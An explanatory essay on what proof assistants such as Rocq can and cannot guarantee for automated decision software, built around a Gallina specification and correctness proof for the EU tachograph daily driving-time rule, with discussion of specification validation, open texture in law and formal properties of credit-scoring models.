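# Proof assistants and automated decision software: what a proof secures and what must still be trusted

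## Decision software, specifications and proof assistants

Automated decision-making (ADM) software is any program whose output is, or settles, a decision about a person or an organisation. Public bodies and firms use it to decide on fines, benefits, permits and access. Proof assistants, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle, are programs that check mathematical proofs written in them by people or AI systems. Someone who has to rely on a decision program can use a proof assistant to prove mathematically that the program follows its rule, provided somebody has first stated the rule precisely enough for such a proof.

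*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) mentions traffic fines, social benefits and building permits as decisions that public institutions can automate. A fine program might take a measured speed and the speed limit, and return an amount. A benefit program might take a household's income and size, and return yes or no. A permit program might compare the height of a planned house with the maximum in the local plan. These are ordinary programs that follow a written rule. The paper leaves out predictive software, such as criminal risk scoring, and decisions that call for discretion.

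Such a program can produce a wrong decision because it departs from the rule. Suppose the rule is to fine anyone who drives faster than 50 km/h, but the programmer typed "50 or more". A driver recorded at exactly 50 then gets a fine with no basis in the rule. A decision can also be wrong because the rule itself is wrong, even if the program follows it perfectly. If a benefit rule counts a repaid loan as income by oversight, a program that applies the rule correctly will wrongly refuse people, and inspecting the code will not reveal the mistake.

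These two failures need different remedies. A specification states in a formal language what the program must do. Proof helps with verification, which means showing that the program meets its specification. Validation means checking whether the specification expresses what its writers meant. Guintchev and colleagues point out that mathematics can't settle this, because there is always a translation between an intention and its wording. They also insist that nobody can prove a program correct against a text in ordinary language. A formal language has a mathematically exact grammar, and each of its sentences has one meaning. Legal English has neither property, so someone has to translate the law into a formal language before any proof can start.

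### The rule and the tachograph

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) limits the hours of lorry and coach drivers. Article 6(1) has two sentences. The first reads, "The daily driving time shall not exceed nine hours." The second allows a driver to extend this to "at most 10 hours not more than twice during the week". No amendment up to 31 December 2024 changed this wording, as the consolidated German edition shows (European Union, *Verordnung (EG) Nr. 561/2006*, 2006). Other paragraphs of Article 6 set further limits, including 56 hours' driving in a week and 90 in any two consecutive weeks.

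Some of the words have technical definitions. A week runs from 00.00 on Monday to 24.00 on Sunday. Daily driving time is the total driving time between the end of one daily rest period and the start of the next daily or weekly rest period, so a "day" need not match a calendar day. Driving time is legally the duration that the recording equipment has registered, or that the driver has entered by hand where the law requires it.

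That equipment is the tachograph. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) describes its parts. A motion sensor supplies a signal for speed or distance. The vehicle unit contains a processor, a memory, a clock that keeps coordinated universal time, a printer, a display and two card slots. Each driver has a smart card, the driver card, that identifies them and stores their activity. According to the European Commission's public outline, *Tachograph*, the card holds at least 56 days of driving activity. New goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes need a tachograph, and since 1 July 2026 so do vans between 2.5 and 3.5 tonnes in international transport for hire or reward.

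*Construction and functional requirements for recording equipment* specifies how the sensor's signal becomes a record. The vehicle counts as moving once the sensor delivers more than one impulse per second for at least five seconds. The unit then sets the driver's activity to driving, and switches it to work when the vehicle stops. The driver can also select work, availability or rest manually. The unit records activity changes with a resolution of one minute. A minute between two driving minutes counts entirely as driving, and any other minute takes the label of the longest continuous activity within it. The resulting record is a sequence of labelled minutes, and a program calculates daily driving time by adding up the driving minutes between two rest periods.

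### The rule as a function

Guintchev and colleagues wrote Article 6(1) as a two-line function in Gallina, the language of Rocq. The first line gives the function's name and the kinds of data that go in and come out:

```
Definition article6_1 (w : list time) : bool :=
```

The second line, which follows directly, holds the test that the function applies to a driver's week:

```
is_weeklyDP w ==> all is_leq_10 w && count is_gt_9 w <= 2.
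```

One can read the two lines aloud as a single sentence, from left to right.

| Symbols | Reading |
| --- | --- |
| `Definition article6_1` | Define a function with the name article6_1 |
| `(w : list time)` | which takes an input w, a list of durations, |
| `: bool` | and returns true or false, |
| `:=` | as follows: |
| `is_weeklyDP w` | if w has the form of a week's daily driving periods |
| `==>` | then |
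| `all is_leq_10 w` | every duration in w is at most 10 |
| `&&` | and |
| `count is_gt_9 w` | the number of durations in w greater than 9 |
| `<= 2` | is at most 2 |
| `.` | (end of the definition) |

True means that the driver complied. The colon stands for "of type". A type is a label for a kind of data, such as a number, a list of numbers or a truth value. Rocq does not allow types to be mixed, which catches mistakes like comparing a list with a number. The type `time` and the three `is_` tests are not part of Gallina; Guintchev and colleagues assume they are already defined. The functions `all` and `count` come from SSReflect, an extension of Rocq. The arrow yields false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so the result is true for a list that fails the format test.

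Anyone typing this in should use the fully bracketed version, which Guintchev and colleagues also print. Under Rocq's standard conventions, `&&` binds more tightly than `<=`, so without brackets Rocq would try to join a truth value to a number and reject the definition.

The function is equivalent to the law but structured differently. The legal text sets a limit of nine hours and then gives an exception to it. In the function, ten hours is the only absolute limit, and a day counts as long if it exceeds nine. A lawyer checking the translation has to notice this rearrangement.

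For simplicity Guintchev and colleagues count time in whole hours, and they remark that minutes would suit the Regulation better. Since the tachograph records minutes, nine hours becomes 540 and ten hours becomes 600:

```
Definition article6_1_min (w : list nat) : bool :=
is_weeklyDP w ==>
  (all (fun d => d <= 600) w && (count (fun d => 540 < d) w <= 2)).
```

Here `nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up, and `fun d => d <= 600` is the test "d is at most 600". Suppose two drivers each worked five driving days and both lists pass the format test.

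| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Days over 540 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week A | 535 | 600 | 540 | 480 | 575 | 2 | true |
| Week B | 550 | 545 | 500 | 541 | 430 | 3 | false |

In week A, no day exceeds 600 minutes, and only days 2 and 5 exceed 540 (day 3 is exactly 540, which doesn't count), so the week is legal under Article 6(1). In week B, no day comes near 600, but days 1, 2 and 4 all exceed 540, and the law permits only two such days. The driver in week B drove less in total, 42 hours 46 minutes against 45 hours 30, but broke the rule by a single minute on day 4. If a programmer had rounded the times down to whole hours, week B's times would have been 9, 9, 8, 9 and 7, and the original function would have returned true.

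A program could print the three long days and their totals along with the result for week B. That output would be a certificate, which is evidence, issued with a single result, that a simple program can check. Here the check is three comparisons with 540.

### Tests and proofs

The program that runs may look different from its specification. Suppose a program goes through the week one day at a time and keeps a counter, k, of the long days so far (those over 540 minutes). It returns false as soon as it reaches a day over 600 minutes or a third long day, and true if it reaches the end of the list. The specification is a condition on the whole list, with no running counter.

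A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. Weeks A and B would make two decent tests. A careful tester would add days of 541, 600 and 601 minutes, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. But testers have to sample. If each of the seven daily totals can be any whole number from 0 to 1,440, there are about 1.3 × 10²² possible weeks, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 400,000 years.

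A proof covers every week by reasoning about an arbitrary one. It must show that for every list w and every starting count k of 0, 1 or 2, the program answers true exactly when no day in w exceeds 600 and k plus the number of long days in w is at most 2.

For the empty list, the program answers true, and the condition holds because k is at most 2. We then assume that the claim holds for some list w and add one more day of d minutes at the front.

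- If d is over 600, the program answers false and the condition fails.
- If d is over 540 but not over 600, it is a long day. With k = 2 the program stops with false, and the condition fails too, since the total is at least 3. With k at 0 or 1 the program carries on through w with k + 1, and the claim for w covers that.
- If d is 540 or less, the counter stays put and the claim for w applies as it stands.

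No other values of d are possible, so the claim also holds for the longer list. It therefore holds for lists of one day, then two, and so on without end. Mathematicians call this argument induction. Setting k to 0 shows that the program and specification agree on every list that passes the format test.

Suppose the programmer had mistakenly typed "540 or more" for a long day. The last case of the proof would then fail at d = 540, where the program raises its counter and the specification does not, and the person writing the proof would get stuck at exactly that value. Guintchev and colleagues remark that people typically find many bugs at this stage, before any machine has accepted anything.

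Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, provide some practical evidence. *QED at Large*, a survey of the field (Ringer, Palmskog and colleagues, 2019), reports that a tool which generates test programs found 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM. It found none in the verified parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. GCC and LLVM are much bigger, so the comparison is rough, but size alone is unlikely to explain why the tool found no bugs in those parts.

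### Inside a proof assistant

The proof above is short enough to check by eye, but ADM programs typically run to thousands of lines, and their correctness proofs become very large. People may then end up believing a proof that nobody has really checked. A proof assistant checks the proof by machine.

The user, who may be a person or an AI system, states the theorem and then enters tactics, which are short commands such as "do induction on w". The large outer part of the assistant carries out each tactic and shows the goals that remain, in this case one for the empty list and one for the longer list. As the user works through these goals, the outer part fills in the small logical steps that a human would skip, until it has a complete, detailed proof. The kernel, the small part that alone decides whether a proof counts, then checks those steps and accepts or rejects the proof. Some kernels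 have fewer than a thousand lines of code. An error by a tactic or an AI system can waste time, but it can't get a false theorem past a correct kernel, so users need to trust the kernel rather than the program that produced the proof.

Kernels come in two designs. In one, used by Rocq and Lean, the system builds the detailed proof as an object and stores it. In these systems a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as it checks that `article6_1 w` is a truth value.

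Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants descend from LCF, which Robin Milner and collaborators developed at Stanford and Edinburgh in the 1970s. In this design, "theorem" is a protected data type in a programming language, and the only functions that can create a theorem are the kernel's fixed inference rules. One rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write programs of any complexity on top of the kernel because those programs can obtain a theorem only by calling its rules. The system does not need to keep the proof afterwards.

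Both designs give similar assurance, though the LCF design relies on the programming language to enforce the type's protection. An outsider can recheck a stored proof with an independent checker, a separately written program such as nanoda for Lean. An LCF-style system can also record its steps for rechecking, but someone has to switch the recording on.

A kernel establishes that a conclusion follows from its starting points, but not that the starting points are true. An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof and on which a theorem may depend. A developer who adds "this program is correct" as an axiom can prove the program correct in one line. Contradictory axioms are worse because they allow a proof of False, a contradiction from which every statement follows. A soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false, can have the same effect.

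After the kernel accepts the proof, the function still has to run on a real machine. One way to do this is extraction, the automatic translation of a proved function into ordinary program code. Ringer and colleagues illustrate it with a small Rocq program that decides whether text matches a pattern. A developer can translate the program into OCaml and then try it on examples with known answers. If the translator has a bug, the running code may behave incorrectly despite the proof. The translator is therefore part of the trusted computing base, which is everything the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. The trusted computing base also includes the kernel, the axioms, the OCaml compiler and the processor.

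Residual trust is what people must still accept on grounds other than the machine-checked proof. A driver fined for week B, for example, would have to trust that the motion sensor worked that Thursday and that the Gallina function means the same as Article 6(1).

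## How a proof moves trust from the program to a checker

The driver in week B has to trust the motion sensor and the translation of Article 6(1), but a proof can free him from trusting the program that examined his days. Guintchev and colleagues describe trust moving in steps. People start by distrusting the program, since virtually all software contains errors, so somebody proves it correct. But such proofs are long, and anyone who doubted the program can doubt the proof too. Guintchev and colleagues suspect that people are less likely to make mistakes in a proof than in code, but concede that they base this mostly on experience. So they have a proof assistant check the proof, and then trust the proof assistant.

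They claim two gains from this. Writing the proof forces somebody to analyse the program closely, which exposes bugs. And one proof assistant can check the proofs of any number of programs, so people can trust that one assistant instead of each program separately. The assistant changes little, and people have debugged it for decades.

Three of the six, Joosten, Sancho Adamson and Solé Sánchez, also co-wrote *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues, 2018). The paper discloses that Formal Vindications, which makes legal software for road transport, funded their research project. This funding is a reason to test the two gains rather than assume them.

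Only the kernel of a proof assistant is small, although Guintchev and colleagues call proof assistants themselves "small computer programs". The requirement that a small kernel can check every proof is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the designer of Automath, a proof assistant from 1967. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) applies this criterion to Lean. The part of Lean that builds proofs counts as untrusted, even though it is itself a formal tool and can draw on a library of over 210,000 theorems.

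Libraries need some care because they can bring in axioms. *Trusting Computations* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2012) reports that Rocq's standard library of real numbers starts from axioms. A program that counts whole minutes can do without those axioms.

Moving trust to a checker also makes sense only if the checker is easier to believe than the proofs. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) repeats J Moore's remark that the code of NQTHM, an older prover, was for a long time longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs. Modern kernels can be much shorter. Boldo and colleagues put the kernel of HOL Light at 200 lines, and Science News, in *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, puts it at fewer than 500, presumably because they draw its boundary in different places.

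### The program and its theorem

Here is the tachograph program from the previous section, with its counter `k` of long days, written in Gallina.

```
Fixpoint check (k : nat) (w : list nat) : bool :=
  match w with
  | [::] => true
  | d :: v =>
      if 600 < d then false
      else if 540 < d then
        (if k < 2 then check (k + 1) v else false)
      else check k v
  end.
```

`Fixpoint` introduces a function that calls itself. The symbol `[::]` is the empty list, and `d :: v` is a list whose first day is `d` and whose remaining days are `v`. The specification is the part of `article6_1_min` that follows the format test:

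```
Definition legal (w : list nat) : bool :=
  all (fun d => d <= 600) w && (count (fun d => 540 < d) w <= 2).
```

The theorem is that the two agree on every list when the counter starts at zero:

```
Theorem check_correct : forall w, check 0 w = legal w.
```

The obvious proof, by induction on `w`, fails even though the program is correct and the theorem is true. Suppose the theorem holds for `v`, and we put a day of 575 minutes in front. The program raises its counter and continues with `check 1 v`. But the assumption is about `check 0 v`, so we can't use it to conclude anything about a run that starts at 1.

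The way out is to prove something stronger, which covers every value the counter can have:

```
Lemma check_from : forall w k, k <= 2 ->
  check k w = all (fun d => d <= 600) w
              && (k + count (fun d => 540 < d) w <= 2).
```

This is the invariant, a relation between the counter and the rest of the list that holds at every step of the run. The condition `k <= 2` is necessary because, with `k` at 3 and an empty list, the program would return true while the right-hand side would be false.

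The induction now works, with the same cases as in the previous section. When a long day raises the counter, the proof uses the assumption for k + 1. This requires k + 1 to be at most 2, which holds because the program has just tested that k is below 2. Setting `k` to 0 in the lemma gives the theorem. A program that first applies the format test `is_weeklyDP` and then runs `check 0` agrees with `article6_1_min` on every list.

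### A planted bug

Changing one symbol in the program makes it test `540 <= d` ("at least 540") instead of `540 < d` ("more than 540"). If a driver drives exactly 540 minutes on three days and less on the others, no day exceeds nine hours, so the specification returns true. The faulty program counts all three days as long and returns false on the third.

A thousand random tests would have about one chance in 400 of exposing this bug, if each test drew seven daily totals uniformly at random from 0 to 1,440 minutes. The faulty program gives a wrong answer only if no day exceeds 600 minutes, at most two days lie between 541 and 600, and the days of exactly 540 bring the count to three or more. That describes 3.28 × 10¹⁶ of about 1.29 × 10²² possible weeks, or one in 393,000, so it would take some 273,000 tests to reach an even chance of finding the bug. Nearly all the weeks that expose it contain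 two days between 541 and 600 minutes and one of exactly 540. A week with exactly three days of 540 and four shorter ones comes up once in 4.3 billion tests.

Most of these tests cannot reveal the bug, because both versions of the program reject any week with a day over 600, and only one random week in 456 has no such day. If the generator drew only from 0 to 600, about one week in 860 would expose the bug, and a thousand tests would have a 69 per cent chance of catching it. Even a tester who thinks of the boundary can miss the bug, since one day of 540 in an otherwise short week only moves the faulty counter to 1, and the answer stays true. Weeks with days of exactly 540 are probably far more common on the road than in random data, because anyone who plans shifts up to the legal limit will aim for nine hours.

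The proof will expose it by getting stuck at `d` = 540, as the previous section showed. With `k` = 2 and no days left, the goal there reduces to `false = true`, which no tactic or AI system can prove unless the axioms are contradictory or the kernel has a soundness bug.

The stuck goal can also be used to construct a failing test. In that goal, the counter is 2, the next day's value is 540, and the list ends there. Two earlier days of 540 would have brought the counter to 2, so the failing test is the list 540, 540, 540.

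Someone new to proof assistants may confuse this with the failure of the first attempt, where the counter was fixed at zero. Putting numbers into the goal helps tell them apart. In the first attempt, the two sides were equal for every choice of numbers, and the proof needed a stronger assumption. Now one choice makes them different, so the program needs a repair, or the specification does, since a failed proof doesn't show which is wrong.

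### One kernel, a hundred programs

The claim that one act of faith replaces many is harder to defend as stated. A hundred decision programs need a hundred specifications, and somebody has to trust each of them as well as the kernel, which makes 101 things to trust. Guintchev and colleagues say that the software is only as good as its specification, but they leave the specifications out of this count.

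Proofs can reduce the amount that people have to read. Suppose each program has 3,000 lines, each specification has 300, and the kernel has 5,000.

| Lines to trust | One program | A hundred programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without proofs | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| With proofs | 5,300 | 35,000 |
| With proofs, if specifications are as long as programs | 8,000 | 305,000 |

For a single program, the proof increases the amount someone must read. For two or more it reduces the reading, and at a hundred there is less than an eighth as much. However many programs share the kernel, the reading can't shrink by more than the ratio of program length to specification length, which here is ten to one. If the specifications are as long as the programs, there is no reduction. The table leaves out the compiler and the processor because they would appear in every row. An extraction tool would add one more shared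 item to the rows with proofs.

Line counts are a crude measure, because a line of the kernel has had many more critical readers than a line of one authority's benefit program. Article 6(1) is too small an example to show any gain in length. Its specification takes two lines and its program nine, so a careful person could read both.

Sharing a kernel also means that one soundness bug puts all hundred proofs in doubt at once. The mistakes in a hundred unverified programs are unrelated, so one in the parking fines program doesn't affect housing benefit. A kernel bug doesn't itself make any program wrong, because a program is wrong only if it has its own bug and the kernel bug caused the kernel to accept a faulty proof of it. But nobody can tell which proofs are affected until a repaired or independent checker has rechecked them all. A later section covers how often kernels have failed in practice.

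### Proofs that nobody reads

Many people would say that a proof nobody has read gives no reason to believe its conclusion. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) used this idea to attack program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, and their argument deserves serious consideration.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Publication does little to establish one. By one estimate the paper cites, mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year and ignore most of them. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the fatal flaw. When an American and a Japanese group reached contradictory results about the same topological object, they exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. A third group's proof then supported the American result.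 The paper argues that errors come to light because other mathematicians read a proof, put it in their own words, generalise it and use the theorem elsewhere, and that a theorem that survives this deserves to be believed.

No program proof will get that treatment, because it is long and shallow and doesn't help anyone working on a different program. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". He can believe it only "as a pure act of faith". Administrative software seems an especially bad case, such as their example of the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Nobody reads rules like these out of curiosity, and they change all the time, so any trust a proof had slowly earned would be lost when the rules were next amended.

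They add an argument that doesn't depend on reading. A proof compares a program with its specification, which is useful only if people derived the two independently. In practice, they say, programmers adjust each to fit the other. With the planted bug, for example, a programmer stuck at `d` = 540 can finish the proof simply by writing `540 <= d` into the specification as well. The kernel will accept the result, and the program will find a driver with three days of exactly nine hours in breach of a rule that the legislator never made.

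De Millo and colleagues predicted that the message "VERIFIED" would never appear for a real system. But thirty years later Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, could point to verified optimising compilers and verified parts of operating systems. These examples show only that people can produce such proofs, not whether anyone should believe them.

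Pollack's answer is the most useful one for someone judging a system. He agrees that belief in mathematics comes from a social process, but argues that machine-checked proofs can be part of it. He separates the questions "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A simple checker can answer the first mechanically, by testing whether the text is a valid proof in the given logic. People can read that checker, argue about it, write another one and run the same proof through both. Their scrutiny moves from the proof to the checker, which is shorter and shared by many of them.

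No machine can settle the informal question of what the theorem means. Pollack says a person must read the statement, the assumptions, and every definition on which the statement depends, directly or indirectly, but need not read the lemmas or the proof. For the tachograph, this means reading `legal` and `is_weeklyDP`, the definitions of `all`, `count` and the comparison signs, and the list of axioms, which should be empty. An auditor can skip `check_from` and its proof. She can also skip the code of `check`, since the theorem fixes its answer for every list, as long as she makes sure that `check` is the program that will run on the device. Pollack warns that she must also trust the part of the software that displays the statement and lists the axioms, since she relies on what it prints on her screen.

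Reading the statement takes thought. Boldo and colleagues give the example of a random number generator whose specification requires only a value between 0 and 1. A function that always returns the same number in that range satisfies the specification, and a correct kernel will accept a proof that it does.

Asperti and colleagues explain that this division of labour is possible because an ordinary mathematical proof both establishes that a statement is true and shows a reader why. A machine can do the checking and leave the explaining to people. They also note that, in any given logical system, there is no upper limit on how long the shortest proof of a short statement can be, so anyone who accepts only readable proofs must give up some true and useful statements. In support, they quote W. D. Maurer, who compared verifiers with compilers in 1979 and observed that nobody reads the machine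 code a compiler produces, and that people came to trust the compiler instead.

Paulson (2023) observes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that machines are usually much stricter than a knowledgeable mathematician, and that formal proofs suffer from too much detail rather than from gaps. The writer's reputation also no longer matters. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified checkers for untrusted solvers, and it accepts results only because a proof assistant or a verified checker accepts them.

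Pollack wanted belief in a formal proof to rest on the same grounds as belief in an ordinary one, but he concludes that a gap remains because machine checking depends on physical hardware. Verifying the hardware and the compiler would produce another enormous proof, which would also need a trusted checker. He settles for the confidence, short of certainty, that comes from running independent checkers on independent machines. That seems enough for deciding a fine or a benefit, since the alternative is an unproved program on the same hardware.

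The objections about the specification have held up better than the one about reading. *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Pomerantz, Glazer and others, 1979), a set of letters the journal printed in reply, includes one by Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company. He wrote that a verifier can demonstrate only that one encoding of a specification does the same as another, which is exactly what `check_correct` states. Such a proof is useful when the encodings differ in structure, as a running counter differs from a condition on the whole list, because the same slip is then unlikely to occur in both, but it is much less useful when one person wrote both in an afternoon. Turner also expected the specification to be about as long as the program, the point in the last row of the table above. In another letter, Richard Hill, who wrote statistical software, said that errors in specifications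 had caused him far more trouble than bugs, which he thought adequate testing would always find. The weeks of exactly 540 minutes suggest that adequate testing is hard to achieve.

Forty years later, Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, had mixed feelings about the paper but kept one of its questions: "Who proves that the specification is correct?" Nobody can prove a specification correct in the way one proves a program correct. But an authority can have someone other than the programmer write the specification, and can treat any change made to it during the proof as a change to the rule, which a lawyer has to approve.

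De Millo and colleagues also warned that designers who believe a system can't fail will remove its safeguards, so that if it does fail, it fails badly. They called this the Titanic effect, and quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, who had made no special provision for exceptions because they expected no run-time errors. The same mistake is possible with the tachograph rule. `article6_1_min` returns true for any list that fails the format test, so a damaged record counts as compliance, and a program that does the same is correct according to the theorem. If an engineer removed the separate test for damaged records because the program had a proof, drivers with damaged records would pass every inspection.

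## Deciding whether a decision can be specified at all

Article 6(1) was easy to turn into a function because the tachograph had already reduced the driver's week to numbers. Few decisions arrive in that state. An authority that wants a proved program should find out whether its rule can become a specification before it pays anyone to write one. It can ask, in this order:

1. Can numbers or fixed categories express the relevant facts?
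2. Does the rule give exactly one answer for every combination of those facts?
3. Does the rule leave the official any choice?
4. Would two competent officials, working separately, reach the same answer?

Guintchev and colleagues think automation makes sense only where numbers, or something similar, can faithfully express what a person did. They note that authorities already automate decisions where this isn't possible, sometimes with bad results. Their study leaves out discretion, prediction and learned models.

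Speed passes this test easily, but driving time passes only because the Regulation defines it as whatever the equipment recorded. Swiss traffic law does not define "driving" by what a device records, and the Federal Supreme Court had to decide whether a motorist who unbuckled his seat belt at a red light did so "while driving". It held that he did. A tachograph, by contrast, would record a halt of several minutes as work.

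A definition in words may not be enough to specify a decision. Canadian law defines intent as "the decision to bring about a prohibited consequence", but Jespersen and colleagues doubt that anyone can break intent down into clear categories, since it depends on circumstances and the person may deny it even to himself. They also repeat an example in which a man has certainly committed one of two crimes, but nobody can show which. Each crime carries two years in prison, so logically he should serve two years, but a court has to let him go. The inputs to a decision program must therefore be facts that somebody has established, which aren't always the same as what is true.

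Catala, a programming language for legislation, can expose incomplete rules. Heydari and Leowald (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop* that a programmer writes a general rule with its exceptions. If one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two apply, it returns a conflict error. If none applies and the general rule's condition is false, it returns an empty error.

Suppose a city fines badly parked cars 60 euros, exempts residents, and charges 200 euros for blocking a fire lane. A resident who blocks a fire lane produces a conflict because both the exemption and the 200-euro charge apply. A visitor's badly parked motorcycle that isn't blocking a fire lane produces an empty result because the general rule covers only cars. The city, not the programmer, needs to decide both cases.

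Gallina does not flag gaps in the law by itself. Rocq requires a function to return a value for every input, so whoever writes the last branch fills any gap, perhaps without noticing. This is why `article6_1_min` returned true for a damaged record.

**Discretion.** Even the driving-time rule leaves room for discretion. Article 12 of the same Regulation lets a driver exceed the limits to reach a suitable stopping place, as far as necessary for the safety of people, the vehicle or its load, and provided that he doesn't endanger road safety. If the driver in week B needed the extra minute on day 4 to reach a safe lorry park, he may have done nothing wrong, but daily totals alone can't establish whether this exception applies. The function's `false` should therefore mean only that the driver exceeded the limits of Article 6(1), not that he should be fined.

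An authority can use old files to test whether its officials agree, but the percentage of matching answers is misleading. Suppose two officials each approve 90 per cent of applications. If they chose which ones at random, they would still agree on 82 per cent of files (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the officials actually agree on 85 per cent of files, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which is poor.

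High agreement suggests that the officials follow some common rule, even if it doesn't prove them right. Somebody could then try to write that rule down.

### Open texture

Legal terms such as "reasonable" or "good faith" are hard to define in advance because nobody can list every situation they will have to cover. Lawyers call this open texture. H. L. A. Hart's example was a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban clearly covers cars, which he placed in the core of settled meaning, but a toy car or a tank on a war memorial falls in the "penumbra of doubt", where a judge must use discretion.

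To find out how common open-textured words are, Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues, in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, had twenty law students mark them in two European data protection laws and two human rights texts. The students agreed poorly when they worked alone, with an average kappa of 0.24. The average kappa rose to 0.70 after each student had reviewed a partner's list. The resulting word list flagged 66 per cent of all clauses.

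That figure is weak evidence about tax or road transport, because the researchers chose texts in which they expected many such words. The jump in kappa is more useful to someone running the test on old files, because people agree much more readily once they have seen a colleague's answer. The two officials therefore need to answer without conferring. In *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025) have since used large language models to find these terms.

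Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, objects to translating law into code, and not only because it is difficult. Under the rule of law, a legislature enacts a text, officials apply it, and an independent court has the final say on what it means. Someone who turns the text into code has to remove its ambiguity, and so decides its interpretation and application at once. She calls this freezing the future. Programmers can add rules for new circumstances, but their decision trees will always lag behind events, whereas a court can apply a word like "reasonable" to a case that nobody imagined. Vague wording also lets the affected person argue about how the law applies to her. If a benefits office accepts only the descriptions that its form offers, a claimant may be unable even to state her case.

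She adds, referring to Gödel, that the mathematical foundations of computing limit what anyone can verify about code. This seems to matter less here, because such results rule out a single method that settles every question about every program. They don't prevent a proof about one particular program, and `check_correct` is such a proof.

The usual reply is that much of the law is already arithmetic. Heydari and Leowald suggest that deadlines, tax computations, eligibility rules and cross-references may leave no room for competing interpretations. They also borrow John Horty's argument that the area of doubt shrinks as courts decide cases. If a court has held that a moped counts as a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun, then a motor scooter that poses the same danger must count too. An ambulance raises a consideration that the court has never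 weighed, so a later court can decide that case either way.

A rule that seems settled can become doubtful again. Guitton and colleagues mention a pregnant woman in Texas who drove in a lane reserved for cars carrying at least two people. After the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, she contested her ticket, arguing that her unborn child was the second person. Applying the rule only requires counting to two, but the dispute was about what to count.

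Builders of legal software have long known the dilemma that Merigoux (2023) describes in *Scoping AI & Law Projects*. They can simplify the law until it fits the model, which makes the model much less useful, or they can keep adding legal practice until nobody can run or maintain the model. A well-known 1986 program that encoded British nationality law chose to simplify. It assumed that every vague condition held and gave qualified answers, in effect "yes, provided that these conditions hold". *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents a framework for formalising legal theories, but still leaves questions of open texture to human experts, who work through them with the software's help.

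The best approach is probably to split the decision between an official and the program. The official decides whether the vague condition holds and records the reasons, and the program calculates what follows. The theorem covers the calculation for every possible finding, and the finding stays open to appeal. This answers much of Hildebrandt's objection, as long as the official can in practice depart from any suggestion shown on the screen.

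### Scores from learned models

A learned model is a program whose internal numbers, called weights, come from a training procedure that fits them to past data. Lenders use such models to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, and benefit offices use them to flag possible fraud. No formula defines a correct score. If a model gives an applicant a 90 per cent chance of repaying and the applicant defaults, that doesn't show the estimate was wrong.

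One can still specify narrower properties. Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, count such partial statements as specifications too. Take a toy credit model, a neural network with two internal units, where x is monthly income in thousands of euros:

```
score(x) = 500 + 20 * max(0, x) - 30 * max(0, x - 3)
```

Monotonicity here means that more income never lowers the score, so score(x) ≤ score(y) whenever x ≤ y. The toy model violates this property because an applicant on 3,000 euros scores 560 and one on 4,000 euros scores 550. If training had produced a weight of 15 instead of 30, the score would keep rising above 3,000 euros, but more slowly, and the property would hold.

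A decision is robust if small changes in the input can't change it. Suppose the lender accepts scores of 550 and above. The applicant on 3,000 euros has 10 points to spare, and the score changes by at most 20 points per thousand euros, so an error of less than 500 euros in the stated income can't turn acceptance into refusal. A program that does this calculation, called a certifier, needs an upper bound on how fast the score can change. The exact maximum is hard to find for a large network. Adding the sizes of the two weights gives a valid but loose bound of 50, which guarantees the acceptance only against errors below 200 euros. If the bound is below the true maximum, the certifier can certify decisions that aren't robust.

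To address the second danger, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote the certifier described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved that when it certifies an output, no change to the input within the stated distance can alter the classification. They also showed that earlier, unverified certifiers could issue false certificates, partly because they relied on approximations that can fall below the true bound. The theorem is about the certifier, so it isn't tied to networks of one size. Dafny checks its proof obligations with an automatic solver rather than a small kernel, so its proofs require trusting more software than proofs in Rocq or Lean do.

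None of this makes a score accurate. A model that gives everybody 560 is perfectly monotone and perfectly robust.

Fairness is harder to specify because people have to choose between definitions. *Trustworthy AI*, a review of formal methods for learned models, points out that some reasonable definitions are incompatible. Suppose 90 per cent of one group would repay and 60 per cent of another. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would make no errors in either group, so it would satisfy a definition that requires equal error rates. But it would approve 90 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, violating a definition that requires equal approval rates. A proof cannot establish which definition to use. The review adds that a guarantee of fairness must also include assumptions about future applicants, and asks how anyone can trust those assumptions when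 they may be the same ones used to build the model.

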